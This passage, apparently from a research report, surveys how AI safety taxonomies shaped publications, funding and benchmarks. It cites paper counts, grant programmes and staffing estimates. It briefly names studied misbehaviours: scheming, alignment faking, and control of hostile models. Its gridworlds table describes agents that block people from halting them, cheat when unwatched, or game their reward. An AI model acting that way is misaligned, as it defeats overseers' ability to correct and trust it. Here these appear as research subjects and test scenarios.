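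CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a much broader definition and looked beyond conferences. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312 per cent over the period, but safety was still only about 2 per cent of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. ETO's *AI safety* page reports that output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China from 2019 to 2024, though American organisations still had many more articles in total.

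The mix of subjects matters more than the total for judging the taxonomies. Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper to one of 19 main subjects. The table below compares 14 of them with the 2016 list.

| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers | Place in the 2016 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | Excluded |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 422 | 19.3% | Excluded, as security or abuse |
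| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | Overlaps with reward hacking and scalable oversight |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | Excluded, as security |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | Mostly excluded, as abuse |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | One of the five problems |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% | Partly excluded, as fairness |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% | Absent |
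| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% | Absent |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% | Absent |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% | Absent |
| Model organisms | 3 | 0.1% | Absent |
| Control (containing a model that may be hostile) | 2 | 0.1% | Absent |
| Biorisk | 1 | Under 0.1% | Excluded, as abuse |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of safety papers. Interpretability, red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which Amodei and colleagues had left to others, make up 60 per cent. Interpretability alone has almost seven times as many papers as scalable oversight. Subjects explicitly excluded in 2016 clearly could still attract many papers. The 2016 list did not mention most of the subjects at the bottom of the table, but several of them hardly existed as research topics before language models became capable, so their low counts may have little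 to do with the omission.

Shares can mislead when a field grows this fast. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, but the number of such papers rose from about 19 to about 417. Agent foundations, the theoretical work that MIRI had promoted, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, although its count rose from roughly six papers to eight. Its share fell because thousands of other researchers entered the field and worked on other topics, not because theorists left.

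Silva and Oduro were surprised to find so few papers on catastrophic risks. Scheming, control, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, although catastrophic risks are central to the public case for AI safety.

The number is probably too low as a measure of interest in these dangers. A paper that tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon could easily count as red-teaming, and many researchers work on alignment training because they fear deceptive models. Silva and Oduro also left out the conferences' datasets and benchmarks tracks, where researchers would naturally submit tests of dangerous capabilities.

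They checked their labels by giving a sample of papers to a model from another company. The two sets of labels agreed on 98 per cent of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper, and on 85 per cent of second-stage decisions about whether safety or ethics was central to it. Cohen's *κ* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. It equals (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. For the second stage *κ* was only 0.46, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72 per cent of papers.

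One of the two researchers then judged the 131 disagreements that mattered most and agreed with the original labels in 96. Errors on this scale would not change the overall trend, but they could easily change the counts in the smallest categories. For example, moving two papers into control would double its count.

### The division between safety and ethics

Amodei and colleagues left fairness to others in 2016, and researchers who study it have since built up their own conferences. Several studies measure how separate safety and fairness researchers now are.

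*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

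Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, counting only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They left out citations because people cite papers for many reasons. The figure therefore measures only collaboration, and a safety researcher who reads and cites ethics papers every week would still count as separate.

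The separation is real, but other results from the same study make it look less severe. Among pairs with one researcher from each camp, 16.9 per cent could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the camp labels were shuffled at random. But among pairs of ethics researchers, only 15.0 per cent could. Ethics researchers were therefore no further from the safety camp than from one another. About half the researchers in the network also had keywords from both camps in their record.

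Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection between the safety and ethics camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that dependence therefore arises because prolific authors are important in any research network, and only a little comes from the division between safety and ethics.

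Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that divide ethics and safety researchers. Some ethics researchers think that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller don't take sides. They propose joint projects, such as a benchmark that a model can pass only if it both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly.

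Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they combined 383 papers from their earlier study with 1,397 more, mainly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other research groups. One author read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and labelled each paper with up to three types of risk and up to three types of remedy.

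Ethics researchers did almost all the work on environmental inequality, management of workers by algorithm, and people's ability to challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers did almost all of it on reward tampering, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. Methods that involve the people affected by a system were common in ethics research but almost absent from safety research.

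The two groups' work still overlapped considerably. Both studied unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, distributional shift and, increasingly, misuse. Both also worked on explaining what models do, but for different purposes. An ethics researcher typically wants to give a rejected loan applicant a reason the applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to predict and prevent a model's failures.

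Safety and ethics papers have also become more similar in wording, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike. If the convergence is real, it matches the later taxonomies, which moved fairness and misuse from the list of exclusions into the main text.

Silva and Oduro are more critical of the division. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. They argue that the definition of AI safety similarly determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They derived three predictions from this, stated what results would contradict each one, and found that all three held.

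They predicted, for instance, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models and seldom on evidence about people.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

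In the last row, Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill millions might therefore be among the 89 per cent counted as not mentioning such harm. The row shows that safety researchers seldom discuss social harms such as discrimination, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to people. The evidence in the middle rows is less open to this objection, and it shows a real weakness in a field whose products have more than a billion users.

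In the study, 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six of those mentioned it only as a detail of a dataset, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, 254 papers discussed race substantially, but only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Just over half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 per cent of all the papers studied.

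The definitions explain part of this. Silva and Oduro told their model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced systems, so few papers on race could have been classified as safety. They acknowledge this, so they also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract and where each paper was published, which don't depend on the label.

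Their best evidence concerns safety tools that cause harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, though it could reasonably be called a side effect of a safety measure.

The reason is less clear. Researchers who study race may prefer conferences where reviewers know the subject. That cannot be the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the mainstream conferences, while fewer than half of the papers on race did. The counts are consistent with Silva and Oduro's theory, but also with a field that inherited a boundary in 2016 and never reconsidered it. Their finding of 28 papers on catastrophe also complicates the theory, because most published safety research concerned neither catastrophe nor social harm.

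### Categories taken from the taxonomies

All these counts have a weakness as tests of whether the taxonomies steered research, because the people doing the counting usually sorted papers into subjects taken from the taxonomies.

| Study | Papers examined | Safety papers | Source of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI clusters with over 1.9 million papers | 15,197 in eight clusters, some of them irrelevant | DeepMind's three categories of 2018 and topics for an Open Philanthropy fellowship |
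| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 2,783 search results | 383 | A DeepMind classification of risks, extended |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | Surveys organised around the five problems of 2016 |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | 2,182 | Anthropic's recommended research directions and the Singapore Consensus, both from 2025 |

If someone used Roytburg and Miller's keywords to test whether the five problems of 2016 became central to the field, the result would make the 2016 list look influential whether or not it was. The keywords include "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", so papers on those problems would be easy to find. A paper on a problem the list omitted might match none of the keywords and so not be counted.

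Silva and Oduro's 19 subjects also include nothing for cyber-defence or societal resilience, so a paper on either would have to be placed under another subject or left out. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to reject papers about protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats. Hendrycks and colleagues had called for work on cyber-defence in 2021, but neither study could have detected whether anyone responded.

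The measured size of the field depends on how papers are labelled. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. The labels matched for most ethics papers. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent as safety, with 31 per cent under reliability, 32 per cent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

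Roytburg and Miller's definition resembles that of the 2021 list, which treats robustness and uncertainty as safety problems. Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition, centred on misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable systems, because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only one total could easily mistake an effect of the definition for a fact about the field.

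A narrow definition can also exaggerate growth. Silva and Oduro count research on adversarial attacks as reliability if the target is a narrow image classifier, but as safety if it is a large language model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would appear to have entered safety, even though the work had hardly changed. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up a quarter of their safety papers, so switches like this could explain a noticeable part of the increase. They could not explain most of it, because interpretability counted as safety throughout, even for small experimental models, and it grew more than twentyfold.

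Citation clusters are a partial remedy. CSET's map groups papers by their citations, without any list of safety problems, and Toner and Acharya applied their categories only afterwards. If a new line of research had formed around side effects, it could have appeared as a cluster under an unexpected name. But Toner and Acharya would still have had to recognise it, and their search began with keywords. CSET researchers have since used the same map to study "trustworthy AI", another way to draw the boundary, according to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*

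### Research outside the conferences

Conference counts also miss a good deal of safety research. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly to avoid counting papers twice, since many authors post their papers online before a conference accepts them. None of these studies covers posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where some researchers publish ideas that never become papers.

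The missing work differs from what conferences publish. For example, companies often release tests of dangerous capabilities themselves. Silva and Oduro's own references include one such study as a preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A handful of such reports would make a large difference in a subject with only 11 conference papers.

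Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's two studies give a rough idea of the effect. Among the 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers in the first study, noise and outliers were the most common type of risk. After they added 1,397 papers from laboratories and individual researchers, the most common type was badly specified systems, including poor benchmarks and unsuitable choices of model. Some of this change may come from their new labelling method, which allowed three risks per paper, but the added papers made up almost four-fifths of the new collection and must have had some influence.

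In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and colleagues (2024) found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also asked what reasons a company had to pursue each approach, such as protecting its reputation, satisfying regulators or making its products more useful.

IAPS, the think tank that published the study, reported few or no papers on multi-agent safety, model organisms, and safety by design, which means building systems that are safe because of how they are constructed. It considered all three unlikely to become more attractive to companies. Silva and Oduro later also found few papers on the first two, counting 19 on multi-agent safety and three on model organisms.

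Commercial incentives explain this pattern at least as well as the taxonomies do. A company that sells a chatbot has a clear reason to stop it from giving offensive or dangerous answers, and red-teaming and alignment training help with that. The company gains much less from studying how its product might interact with a competitor's. Critch and Krueger covered multi-agent safety at length in 2020, but the three companies had published nothing specifically on it by July 2024.

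That zero also depends on how Delaney and colleagues defined safety research. They note that DeepMind had published papers on interactions between agents in general, but they did not count them. Research that followed the cooperative agenda of Dafoe and colleagues could have fallen outside the count for the same reason.

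## What the funding records show

Grants are easier to date than research trends. A funder publishes a call for proposals that states the money available and the eligible subjects, and later announces the winners. If a taxonomy influenced funding, its headings should appear in calls written soon after it was published, and the winners should be working on those subjects.

The earliest grant programme closely matches its list of research priorities, but the match proves little because the two look like parts of one plan. The Future of Life Institute published the research priorities of Russell and colleagues in January 2015, and that July it gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research teams. Like the list, the grants covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Tegmark co-wrote the list and was also the institute's president.

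### From a 2021 list to a 2023 call

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at American universities, is a better test because none of the taxonomies' authors ran it. Hendrycks and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in September 2021. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post, mentions "a year of negotiation", which suggests that talks about a new NSF programme had begun by early 2022. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, came out on 27 February 2023 and offered $20 million for about 18 projects over two years, with $5 million of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. One reader of the LessWrong post compared the $20 million with an estimate that global spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million.

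The call resembles the 2021 list in wording as well as subject. NSF begins by observing that AI systems are rapidly growing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. The abstract of *Unsolved Problems* opens with the same three points in the same order. NSF then asks for systems that are "robust to extreme events" and for ways to monitor them for anomalous behaviour, which correspond to the first two headings in the 2021 list, Robustness and Monitoring. Its examples of hidden failures include unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and "competently achieving unintended objectives", both of which Hendrycks and colleagues had discussed. Whoever drafted the call had probably read the paper or had help from someone who had.

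NSF also rejected projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them better at standard tasks. Hendrycks had used a similar rule in 2022 to choose problems for *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. NSF's rule was looser, as another LessWrong reader noticed, because it still seemed to allow tools that might improve a model's capabilities more than its safety.

The call otherwise differed from the list, leaving out most of Alignment and all of Systemic Safety. NSF invited work on interpretability, which had no heading in 2021, and excluded work on defending systems against attackers, which had been a large part of Robustness. According to Granted's *AI Forge* (2026), an article on a grants website, NSF funds research on trustworthy AI through a separate programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. NSF may therefore have excluded work on defence against attackers because of how it divides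 its budget, rather than because it thought the work unimportant.

NSF's main addition was to require guarantees. Applicants had to define precisely what "safe" meant for their system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and show by mathematics or experiment how far the system met the definition. This requirement resembles the verification problem in the 2015 list.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned to spend in one of the two years. The table sorts the projects by the main subject of each one's NSF summary.

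| Main subject | Projects | Example | Nearest heading in a taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events and changed conditions | 3 | Keeping power networks safe during unexpected events | Distributional shift (2016), Robustness (2021) |
| Learning safely by trial and error | 3 | Reinforcement learning with mathematical guarantees | Safe exploration (2016) |
| Monitoring | 2 | A supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes | Monitoring (2021) |
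| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT | Alignment (2021), roughly |
| Assessing and verifying safety | 1 | Safety assessments for autonomous systems | Verification (2015) |

The awards follow the 2021 list less closely than the call does. Three projects belong under safe exploration, a 2016 heading that Hendrycks and colleagues had dropped. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although NSF had invited proposals on it. Only two concern generative AI, and several of the others deal with robots, vehicles or power networks.

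The demand for guarantees probably explains much of this. Control engineers and roboticists have long had methods for proving that a machine will stay within set limits, whereas an interpretability researcher in 2023 would have struggled to put an error bound on a finding. Each summary is only a sentence or two, so some projects may include interpretability work that NSF did not mention. Still, the taxonomy seems to have influenced what NSF asked for more than what researchers offered, since many proposed to work on problems their fields already studied.

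### Funders that wrote their own lists

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning systems far more capable than people (Aschenbrenner, 2023). *Superalignment Fast Grants* named interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation as research topics, the last being the study of how a strong model behaves after a weaker supervisor has trained it. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. At least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, according to *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

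Nobody could have derived this selection from either of the best-known lists. Amodei and colleagues had excluded interpretability in 2016, Hendrycks and colleagues had given scalable oversight no heading in 2021, and weak-to-strong generalisation was new. Jan Leike's role as one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team explains the choice better, since he had made the supervision of hard-to-check work the centre of the 2018 agenda on reward modelling.

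By 2025 Open Philanthropy was in effect writing its own taxonomy. Its 2021 call listed four research directions, while *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy had about $40 million to spend over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others.

In this call, Open Philanthropy was most eager to pay for work that conferences had barely covered. Its favourite areas include "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold against models trying to defeat them, tests on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, and studies of models that pretend to be aligned. Silva and Oduro found almost no conference papers on control or model organisms. Interpretability, the subject of hundreds of papers, accounts for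 most of the seven areas under "model transparency", but only one of the seven is a favourite. Of the five problems of 2016, only reward hacking has an area named after it, and that area is not a favourite. Scalable oversight appears only as a subject for control evaluations.

The funder chose the call's 21 areas with its technical advisers and admitted a bias towards subjects that its grant evaluators already knew. It did not present the call as a correction to earlier taxonomies. Because it said it would give priority to applications within those areas, the call could influence what researchers proposed in a way that an academic list could not, though the funder expected to support some work outside them.

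The UK government's AI Security Institute launched a similar programme, the Alignment Project, in 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute reports awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, an average of about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

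*Methodology*, a guide to one of the main surveys of the field, includes the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call among its "reviews and taxonomies", next to the Singapore Consensus. When a funder writes such a list, the list clearly affects where its money goes. The remaining question is where the funder got its ideas, and Open Philanthropy got them largely from its own staff and advisers.

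### Money for subjects the lists left out

Other programmes paid for work that most taxonomies had omitted. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports the field that Dafoe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Its awards include $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky for a project on adapting quickly and safely to new teams (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). This is a clear case of a published agenda leading to funding, but Dafoe and colleagues also helped to create the funder.

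The AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants are a more independent case. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when AI becomes part of healthcare, energy grids and other essential systems. Cummings notes that most safety funding concerns the behaviour of individual models.

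The institute uses the word "systemic" more as Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* does than as the 2021 list does, so the shared word is weak evidence that it took the idea from that list. The dates are also evidence against influence from the Singapore lists. Open Philanthropy was already pointing applicants towards these grants in its 2025 call, which closed on 15 April. Tegmark and colleagues were still working on their draft that month. The UK had money for the subject more than a year before Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience a fourth area.

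AI companies funded work on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, called for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology, which received a grant for a system to detect biological threats. Anwar and colleagues had given misuse its own heading earlier in 2024, but the companies were also worried about their own products, so the timing doesn't show whether the paper or that worry led to the funding.

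Taxonomies have excluded policy more consistently than any other subject, yet it has had funders throughout. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for governance work on six subjects, including law and international governance, according to *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts its total recommendations at $34.33 million. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, wants to support liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres, among other restrictions on AI. Researchers who compiled technical lists left policy to other people, and funders seem to have understood the exclusion that way too.

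| Programme | Call | Money | Closest relation to the taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | About $7 million, 37 grants | Shared a leader with the 2015 list |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20 million planned; one announcement of $10.9 million, 11 grants | Borrowed wording from the 2021 list |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | December 2023 | $10 million | Shared a leader with the 2018 agenda |
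| Frontier Model Forum | Late 2024 | Over $5 million, 11 grants | Covered misuse, excluded in 2016 |
| AI Security Institute, systemic grants | By early 2025 | About £4 million, 20 grants | Filled a gap before the lists did |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Early 2025 | About $40 million planned | A new list by the funder |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | 2025 | Over £27 million, over 60 grants | A new list by the funder |

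### Staff and money by research area

Calls for proposals show what funders wanted, but not how many people ended up working on each problem. Three annual surveys offer estimates. The most recent, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers about 70 lines of research and estimates full-time equivalents for most of them, counting two half-time people as one. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. They also left out misuse, policy and resilience, so the survey can't be used to judge how those subjects fared.

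| Research area | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Funders named | Place in earlier lists and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training on their output | Over 500 | Most of the industry | Overlaps with scalable oversight (2016) |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 | None | Excluded in 2016 as transparency |
| Safeguards on models in use | Over 100 | Most of the big companies | Mostly excluded in 2016 as abuse |
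| Safety of reinforcement learning | 20–70 | Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving, two universities | Reward hacking (2016) |
| Mild optimisation | 10–50 | Google DeepMind | MIRI's agenda (2016) |
| Control | 5–50 | None | A favourite in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
| Tools for aligning several AI systems | 10–15 | Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation | ARCHES (2020) |
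| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 | AI companies and EleutherAI's funders | OpenAI's 2023 call |
| Theory of systems that accept correction | 1–10 | None | MIRI's agenda (2016) |

These numbers fit the publication counts. Far more people work on interpretability than on reward hacking, a listed problem, even though reverse-engineering is only one of more than a dozen interpretability entries in the survey. Little work was being done on interacting systems five years after Critch and Krueger, and separately Dafoe and colleagues, made the case for it, despite a foundation devoted to the subject.

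Funding a research topic does not necessarily create a field. OpenAI named weak-to-strong generalisation in a $10 million call for proposals, but two years later a survey by Arb Research found the equivalent of only 2 to 20 people working on it. Some grant-holders may have moved to related subjects, such as debate between models, which the survey lists separately.

Changes from year to year are less reliable. The 2023 survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, estimated that about 63 people were testing what models can do, and both later editions estimated more than 100. That growth is plausible. But the estimate for people adjusting models by training on their output fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, and it is hard to believe that half of them left while the companies were expanding.

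Funding is harder to divide by subject. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives publicly announced funding for small groups to the nearest dollar, such as $2,642,273 for the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and $700,050 for Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in a model during training. For large areas it gives only guesses, such as "Tens of millions?" for evaluations. Arb Research stopped collecting public funding figures in 2025.

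Totals by funder are easier to find. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
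| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Including the smaller funders, the bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though some grants appear twice because one funder passed money to another. The forecasts are rough. Longview's, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The totals also include policy work and training programmes, so they cannot be compared directly with spending on technical research.

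Coefficient Giving provided about 70 per cent of the field's philanthropic funding in 2025, so a taxonomy could affect most of that money by influencing one organisation. But Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than open applications. Even if it spent all $40 million from its 2025 call that year, it awarded nine-tenths of its AI safety grant money outside the call's 21 headings.

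The OpenAI Foundation may change how funding is divided among subjects. Its resilience team concentrates on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, which closely matches the priorities that Casper and Mindermann published in July 2026. The foundation had already announced $130 million in grants by about that time, so it is very unlikely to have taken its priorities from them. Both were probably responding to the same incidents and new models.

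### Shared authors, advisers and grantees

Personal ties could explain many of the matches between lists and grants. Jacob Steinhardt was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy by 2016 and co-wrote the lists of 2016 and 2021. Open Philanthropy helped pay for an NSF call that echoed the 2021 list. Hendrycks, that list's lead author, directs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funds. NSF barred Open Philanthropy employees from taking part in any proposal, even without pay, but did not mention the organisation's advisers or grantees in the rule.

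The ties continued as people changed jobs. John Schulman, another co-author of both lists, now helps fund Transluce, a non-profit where Steinhardt works on using AI to explain other AI systems. Wojciech Zaremba, who also funds Transluce, leads the resilience team at the OpenAI Foundation. Karnofsky, who recommended *Concrete Problems* to Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2016, has since joined Anthropic, as have Amodei, Olah and Leike. Anthropic backs the Alignment Project. The surveys are not independent either, because Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's 2025 edition.

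None of this suggests misconduct. A funder new to a technical subject has to ask somebody what is worth supporting, and in 2016 few people could answer. Steinhardt could have given Open Philanthropy the same advice then without publishing anything, so the NSF call is stronger evidence that a published list mattered. The call's wording follows the paper, and an outside agency had to approve it.

### Spending inside companies

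The largest gap in the records is what the AI companies spent on safety. Arb Research estimates that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at one of the five large developers it compared, and less than 1 per cent at another, but it gives no safety spending figure for any of them. It reports that Google DeepMind spent a total of £1.3 billion in 2024, a figure that excludes most costs, such as the computing for its Gemini models. If 2 per cent of that had gone to safety, it would have been £26 million, about as much as the first round of the Alignment Project.

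Companies pay for most of the work on adjusting models and on safeguards, so grant records are weak evidence of what influenced those areas. Research on several interacting systems gets more of its money from foundations, so its small number of staff is reasonable evidence that publishing an agenda did not bring in much money.

A taxonomy could also directly affect budgets inside a company. Arb Research identifies the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda. That paper may well have influenced more spending than any list by academics, but only people at Google DeepMind can compare the paper's four risk areas with the company's budget.

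## What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks are public, unlike most company budgets, so anyone can see which safety problems researchers know how to measure. To turn a heading such as "side effects" into a benchmark, researchers have to design situations where the problem can occur, choose a numerical measure of how badly a system does, and release both so that others can run the same test.

A benchmark lets researchers test a new method quickly and compare their results with everyone else's. Without one, they must first design a measurement and persuade reviewers to trust it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that popular benchmarks affect where research effort and funding go. The effect is probably strong in this field, since almost 94 per cent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted use automated measurements.

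### AI Safety Gridworlds

In 2017 Leike and colleagues noted that shared data sets had sped up other parts of machine learning, and that safety had no comprehensive equivalent. Their AI Safety Gridworlds are simulated worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. An agent moves one square at a time, and in several of the worlds it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step.

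In each world, the agent learns from a reward *R*, which it can see, while a hidden performance score, *R\**, measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The world poses a robustness problem if the two scores are the same and a specification problem if they differ.

| Problem | What can go wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The agent presses a button that stops people from halting it | Specification |
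| Side effects | It pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out | Specification |
| Absent supervisor | It takes a forbidden shortcut only when nobody is watching | Specification |
| Reward gaming | It puts a bucket over its head, so that all the tomatoes look watered | Specification |
| Self-modification | It drinks whisky for 5 points and then moves mostly at random | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | It falls into lava because a bridge has moved by one square since training | Robustness |
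| Adversaries | An enemy predicts which box it will open and puts the reward in the other | Robustness |
| Safe exploration | It walks into water and breaks while still learning | Robustness |

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for the side-effects world. If the agent pushes the box straight down into the corner, it gets *R* = 45, but the hidden penalty of 10 makes *R\** = 35. If it takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box sideways, both scores are 43. An agent that maximizes only *R* will therefore push the box into the corner.

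Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the specification worlds. This was expected, because neither algorithm had a way to infer what the designers had left unsaid. Leike and colleagues accepted that judging an agent by a score it never sees might seem unfair, but argued that agents are likely to be judged this way in real use. They presented the worlds as a minimal check, since an agent that fails in them is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. An agent that passes may only have learned behavior specific to these worlds, such as being careful with boxes.

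The gridworlds are good evidence that the 2016 list influenced research. "AI Safety Gridworlds" appeared a year later, covers four of the list's five problems, and cites Amodei and colleagues on side effects. Its world with the box closely resembles an experiment they had proposed. Leike and colleagues left out the fifth problem, scalable oversight, along with interpretability and problems involving several agents. They found these harder to specify as gridworlds but did not consider them unimportant.

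### Side effects and safe exploration after 2017

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, describes a harder test of side effects. The test uses the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, and one careless step can set off changes that spread for a long time. SafeLife generates its levels at random, and each has many possible side effects, whereas a gridworld level has only one, which happens immediately.

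Researchers still had to decide what counted as a side effect. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) calls this a major difficulty, especially for a measure meant to work in many settings. One proposal was to penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue some unrelated goal. An agent that destroys part of its world usually loses options, so the penalty discourages damage without requiring a list of things to protect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the idea to SafeLife with a single unrelated goal.

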